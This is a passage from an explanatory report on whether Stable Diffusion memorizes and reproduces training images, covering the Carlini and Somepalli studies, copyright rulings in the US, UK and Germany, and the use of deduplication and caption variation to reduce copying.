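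DeviantArt made the most specific argument from the research. It pointed out that Carlini's team had tested the 350,000 training images repeated most often in the data and found only 109 near-copies (the uncorrected total). The company argued that this made it implausible that version 1.4 could reproduce the plaintiffs' works. Orrick answered that Carlini's paper was only one part of what made the claims plausible. He added that he could not end the case based on the defendants' view of the paper's methods and sample size, because the artists strongly disputed it.

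DeviantArt's argument may do better once the judge can weigh evidence. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, and an ordinary illustration is unlikely to appear that often. But all 109 are copies of nearly whole pictures, so they are little evidence of whether the model can reproduce a character or another protected part of a work. The research mattered more in the claim against DeviantArt than in the others. The artists had no examples of DreamUp copying their work, and Orrick let that claim continue based on academic studies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the artists' other allegations about the model.

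The artists did lose some claims, including one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Under certain conditions, the act forbids removing copyright information, such as an artist's signature, from a work. Orrick acknowledged that the law was unsettled but held that such a claim requires an identical copy. The artists had not alleged that any output was identical to one of their works, so he dismissed the claim permanently.

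### Carlini's reply to the lawyers

In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) responded to lawyers on both sides. In one legal filing, lawyers had argued that researchers "largely failed to extract expressive material" from AI models, citing 109 copies out of 175 million pictures. Carlini calls this use of 175 million "just wrong". He explains that the method required 500 tries per caption, so the right number to divide by is 350,000.

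He thinks even this corrected rate could mislead, because his team was looking for private information, such as pictures of people's faces, rather than art. He writes that a study designed around copyright might have found much more copying, but his team didn't run one. Although the team was interested in privacy, it chose captions by how often their images were duplicated, whatever the images showed, which is why the results include logos and products. The strict pixel test is a stronger reason to think the team missed copying relevant to copyright.

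Carlini also stresses that his papers give lower bounds. Stable Diffusion 1.4 memorized at least the 107 images his team recovered, and probably others. But the share of all training images that the model memorized could be lower than the 0.03 percent rate, because the team picked the images it thought most likely to be memorized.

In their amended complaint, the artists' lawyers quote a statement by Carlini's team that diffusion models "are explicitly trained to reconstruct the training set". Carlini explains that the sentence describes only the training method, which differs from that of an older kind of image generator. The purpose of building a diffusion model is not to get the training pictures back.

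He draws on a distinction that some of his co-authors have made between a model's "objective", the mathematical function used in training, and its "goal", what its developers want it to do. In January 2023 the artists' lawyers had said that the model's "primary goal" was to reconstruct the training images. In November they changed this to "primary objective", but still used it to argue that the model's purpose is to copy.

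Carlini also comments on the photo agency Getty Images' American lawsuit against Stability AI. He quotes a statement from Getty's side that independent researchers have seen Stable Diffusion memorize and regenerate specific training images, and says it cites his paper. He considers the statement accurate but doubts it helps Getty much, because his team found no copies of Getty's pictures.

Carlini praises Orrick's answer to DeviantArt for recognizing the limits of the study. He also agrees with a ruling in a case about GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, in which the judge gave little weight to another of Carlini's papers, partly because it did not concern the plaintiffs' own work. He advises lawyers to collect their own evidence or find research that addresses the legal question directly.

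### Where the cases stand

Getty's American case is still far from trial, although its separate British case has produced a judgment. *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, gives the schedule set in November 2025. The judge planned a hearing in July 2027 on motions that could end the case, and a trial in January 2028.

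Orrick has postponed a key hearing in the artists' case twice in 2026. He had scheduled a hearing on summary judgment, which would let him decide claims without a trial, for 4 November 2026. In February he moved it to 17 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026). A second order, dated 28 September, reportedly moved it to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He is also due to consider at that hearing whether the artists can represent a larger class of copyright owners.

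According to PayAuthors, a website that tracks such cases, Orrick set no trial date and does not expect to allow further delays. The site lists 8 December 2026 as the deadline for the first expert reports, in which each side can present its own tests of the models.

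## Do the findings show that a model holds copies, and what do they imply for training data?

The two studies show that Stable Diffusion sometimes outputs copies of its training images. They are also good evidence that its weights hold enough information to redraw some of those images, but lawyers disagree about whether that makes the weights a copy. Neither study shows that training the model was unlawful.

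### Outputs, weights and training

Three claims each need their own evidence: that a model sometimes outputs a copy, that its weights contain one, and that its developers broke the law by training it. People on both sides of the copyright debate often conflate them.

Developers have to copy pictures to train on them, even if the finished model memorizes none. Both sides in Getty's British lawsuit accepted that training Stable Diffusion had involved storing copies of Getty's pictures, according to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Stability AI kept the training images on rented servers and loaded temporary copies into the chips that trained the model. A copyright owner can object to those copies without evidence about what the model outputs. A court could also find that training was fair use and still hold that a particular output infringes.

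Carlini rejects the simplest argument on each side. His experiments show that models can reproduce training data, so developers can't say that their models are incapable of it. He also says that an author who claims a model reproduces an entire book word for word is probably wrong, though this is technically possible.

### Copies or instructions?

*The Files Are in the Computer* (2024), by the computer scientist Cooper and the law professor Grimmelmann, makes the fullest argument that a model's weights can contain copies. They say a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that work. Memorization happens during training, so in their view a copied output is only a sign of what the model already contains.

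Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that, under copyright law, a model is a "copy" of any work it has memorized. The American Copyright Act defines copies as objects that hold a work in a fixed form from which people can perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A DVD qualifies, although people need a player to watch the film. On this reading, a model can be a copy of a picture even though nobody can point to the place in the weights where the picture is stored. Cooper and Grimmelmann do not say that such copies infringe, and they take no position on how courts should decide the pending cases.

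The economist Tyler Cowen mocked this kind of reasoning by saying that you can find any newspaper article in a toothpick if you measure the toothpick precisely enough and translate the measurements in the right way. His point was that the article comes from the person choosing the measurements, just as the copy comes from a user who writes a sufficiently contrived prompt.

That objection works only when the prompt contains much of the information in the output. The words "Ann Graham Lotz" can't contain a photograph of her. In a footnote to their 2023 paper, Carlini's team left open whether a model holds copies. In his 2025 essay, Carlini writes that the only possible explanation for the Lotz picture is that the model has "somewhere internally stored" it. He is a little uneasy with this language. When discussing an older text model, he puts "inside" in quotation marks and adds that there is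 no real inside.

Some of Somepalli's examples pass the same test. The phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" doesn't mention a sofa, so the details of the sofa that kept appearing must have come from the weights. But her team also counted looser matches, many of which would not meet Cooper and Grimmelmann's requirement of a near-exact copy. The near-exact copies that Carlini's team recovered are better evidence that a model holds copies.

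Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Stability AI, is unsure whether a model holds a copy or instructions for making one. The two are hard to tell apart, since a JPEG file is also a set of numbers that software uses to redraw a picture. The main difference is that a JPEG's numbers describe one picture, while a model uses the same weights for everything it draws. For images that come back almost unchanged from a short prompt, Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument that the model holds a copy is stronger, because the Copyright Act's test is whether a machine can reproduce the work, and the Act doesn't specify how the information must be arranged.

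Their argument covers only memorized works, so it does not support the compressed copies theory, in which the weights contain every training image. In the Getty case, an expert witness, Professor Brox, pointed out that the full LAION-5B collection takes up about 220 terabytes and the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 only 3.44 gigabytes. The weights are more than 60,000 times smaller, so they can't hold all the images, but they have plenty of room for some. Even at 100 kilobytes each, the hundred or so images that Carlini's team recovered would fill only about 0.3 percent of the file.

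### How authorities have answered

The US Copyright Office concluded in the May 2025 pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training that if a model has memorized substantial protected expression from a work, the model's weights can fall under the copyright owner's exclusive rights. It expected some uses of works for training to be fair use and others not, depending on the facts.

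A Munich court went further in November 2025, in GEMA v. OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, showed that ChatGPT returned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models' parameters contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction separate from the copies in the outputs. Germany allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this exception does not cover memorized lyrics. The decision came from a court of first instance and concerned text, so it only indirectly supports claims about image generators.

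In another European case, this one about outputs, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its chatbot Gemini gives infringing responses, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

The British judgment in Getty's case, also from November 2025, conflicts less with the Munich ruling than it seems to. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that Stable Diffusion's weights are not an infringing copy, and she wrote that the model "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works". But the judgment uses "Copyright Works" to mean Getty's pictures, and Getty never claimed that the weights contained them.

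Getty argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Smith accepted that an intangible thing, such as an electronic file, can be an infringing copy. But she held that it must have contained a copy at some point, so using copies to make the model was not enough. She drew on an earlier case in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the copied work.

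The technical experts on both sides had agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images "nearly identical" to training images, as well as images derived from them in whole or in part. That covers the near-complete copies found by Carlini's team and the partial ones found by Somepalli's. But Smith had no evidence that the model had memorized any of Getty's pictures. A copyright owner who could prove memorization would have a different case, and might even benefit from her view that an infringing copy has to contain a copy.

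The judgment also leaves open whether training was lawful. Getty dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It dropped its claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts that had produced them. In a second ruling, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith dismissed both claims but required the order to say that Getty had abandoned them, so nobody could later suggest the court had decided them.

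In the same ruling, she let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she called a novel point with a real prospect of success. Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Since the appeal concerns the wording of a statute, it is unlikely to settle how much Stable Diffusion has memorized.

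### How often the copied images were duplicated

Developers can also try to stop models from memorizing pictures, and the usual advice is to remove duplicates from the training data. Somepalli and colleagues tested the reasoning behind this in their first paper. They picked 1,000 images at random from the part of LAION they could search and counted the near-identical copies of each. They then generated 1,000 pictures, found the closest match for each, and counted the near-identical copies of that match.

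| Images | Average number of times duplicated |
|---|---|
| Random LAION images | 11.6 |
| Closest matches to generated pictures | 3.1 |
| Closest matches scoring above 0.5 | 34.1 |

The team was surprised that random images had more duplicates than typical matches, but the way they chose the images may explain part of the difference. An image that appears 500 times in LAION is 500 times as likely to be drawn at random as one that appears once, which raises the average. A search for the closest match has much less of this bias, so 3.1 is probably the fairer comparison for 34.1. But if the 34.1 figure comes from the same 1,000 pictures, it is based on only about 19 of them, and a few heavily duplicated images could account for much of it.

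Duplication appears to encourage copying, but Somepalli's team called it an "incomplete" explanation. Models they trained on small collections of images copied heavily, although those collections probably contained no duplicates. They also noted that duplicating every image 1,000 times would make no difference if the total amount of training stayed the same. Duplication matters because it makes the model train on some images much more often than others.

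### Captions matter too

For the follow-up paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli and colleagues searched 8 million LAION images for groups of at least 250 near-identical pictures. They found about 50 groups, containing some 45,000 images. A few groups consisted of placeholders from broken web links.

Somepalli's team gave Stable Diffusion 40 captions from each group. Version 1.4 copied pictures from some groups, but only those whose captions were also similar to one another. Version 2.1, whose developers had removed duplicates, copied almost nothing from these groups. It still produced apparent copies from real users' prompts, and Webster also found copying by models trained on de-duplicated data.

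To study captions directly, the team trained version 2.1 further on small collections, including one of 10,000 LAION images and Imagenette, which contains pictures from ten ImageNet categories. They generated 4,000 pictures with each model, using the kind of captions it had trained on. They reported the similarity score that the closest 5 percent of pictures exceeded, because an average would have hidden a few copies among thousands of ordinary pictures.

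On Imagenette, the model copied least when every picture had the same caption, "An image", and most when each picture had its own description, written by the captioning software BLIP. Unique captions made of random words led to less copying than the BLIP descriptions. Somepalli's team concluded that specific captions work like "keys" to particular images, and work best when they describe what is in the picture.

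The model trained on individual descriptions copied more than the one trained on vague captions, but it also produced much better pictures. The team found it more useful to give the same image many different captions. Copying rose with the number of duplicates when they repeated images with the same captions, but fell when they varied the captions. If a picture has twenty captions, any one of them is less likely to reproduce it.

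The team also found that models were somewhat more likely to copy simple images, such as those that compress well. This relationship was statistically clear but weak, with correlations of about −0.3.

### The proposed fixes and their costs

Somepalli's team tested several fixes based on this idea. The most effective was to write 20 extra captions for each training image with BLIP and pick one at random each time the image came up in training. For models that already exist, the best option was to add random words to the user's prompt or replace words in it. The results for the 10,000 LAION images were:

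| Training data | Measure | No fix | Many captions per image | Random words in prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added duplicates | Similarity score | 0.638 | 0.420 | 0.524 |
| | FID | 18.72 | 16.63 | 18.67 |
| | CLIP score | 30.52 | 30.27 | 29.54 |
| Duplicated images and captions | Similarity score | 0.663 | 0.470 | 0.555 |
| | FID | 16.94 | 16.22 | 17.75 |
| | CLIP score | 30.62 | 30.03 | 29.69 |

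FID measures how closely the generated pictures resemble the training pictures as a group, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match their prompts, and higher is better.

Without a fix, at least 5 percent of pictures scored above 0.6, while with many captions per image, fewer than 5 percent scored above 0.5. FID improved and the CLIP score fell only slightly. But FID is not an ideal check here, since a model that perfectly reproduced its training set would score very well on it. Somepalli's team also found that FID got moderately worse when they used varied captions with higher levels of duplication.

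Developers who use many captions have to train the model again, and for a collection of 2 billion images they would need 40 billion extra captions. Adding random words to the prompt takes much less work, but it reduces copying less and can change what the user asked for. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt for the Lotz photograph became "Living in polaris the Light atrix with Ann Graham ancy Lotz turban".

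### Is removing duplicates enough?

In the table, the model trained on duplicated images and captions scored 0.663, and the one trained without added duplicates scored 0.638, so duplication made little difference. Keeping the duplicates but varying the captions lowered the score to 0.470.

These experiments probably make removing duplicates look less useful than it is. The team trained the model on each of the 10,000 images about 160 times on average, so even images without duplicates were repeated many times. A developer training on billions of images would normally repeat each one far less, so duplicates would account for more of the repetition. Version 2.1 copied almost nothing from the 50 LAION groups, which is better evidence that removing duplicates reduces copying of the images it targets.

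Somepalli and colleagues recommend merging large groups of near-identical images before training and writing new captions for the duplicates that remain. They would allow some repetition, for example of famous paintings or the Eiffel Tower, because copying those may be acceptable. They also suggest checking generated images against the training set and discarding close matches.

Removing duplicates does less to stop a model from reproducing a protected character than from reproducing a specific image. The law professor Matthew Sag calls this the "Snoopy problem" in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023). A model can learn to draw Snoopy from thousands of different pictures without memorizing any of them.

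The choice of fix also matters for the dispute over weights. Adding random words to prompts, or blocking copied pictures before users see them, doesn't change the weights, so if Cooper and Grimmelmann are right, the model would still be a copy of whatever it has memorized. Removing duplicates from the training data and varying the captions can reduce what the model memorizes. These options also make developers partly responsible for memorization, since Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that how much a model memorizes depends on choices made in training. None of these measures would make it lawful to train on pictures if the developers needed permission and didn't have it.

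### Who can search the training data?

Somepalli's team could do this work because LAION is public, but storage costs kept them from searching all of it. The larger search in the follow-up covered only about 40 percent of the dataset.

Outsiders can sometimes detect copying even when a model's developers keep the training data secret, as Webster did with Midjourney. But they can detect copies only of pictures they already know about or can find. Without the training set, they can't search for unexpected matches, such as a sofa from an unrelated advertisement. They therefore can't use the Somepalli team's method to measure how often the model replicates its training images, and a failure to find copies proves very little.

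Lawsuits can give a few people access to such data. Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios are suing Midjourney in California, and on 29 September 2026 Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement on how the company must hand over its training data. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), Midjourney must copy all the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model to cloud storage controlled by the studios' outside lawyers and experts. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, and the studios can question that person.

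The transfer includes captions and any embedding vectors Midjourney has kept. These vectors are much like the feature vectors Somepalli's team used to search for matches. The studios' experts could therefore repeat her team's experiment on a commercial generator and search all of its training data instead of a small part, provided they can also generate enough pictures.

The artists suing Stability AI and Midjourney have also received training data. Midjourney reported by January 2026 that it had substantially finished giving them the relevant data on hard drives (*Andersen v Stability AI Joint Case Man Statement*, 2026). Independent researchers have no such access in either case, so they will probably learn only what the two sides put in public filings or present at trial.
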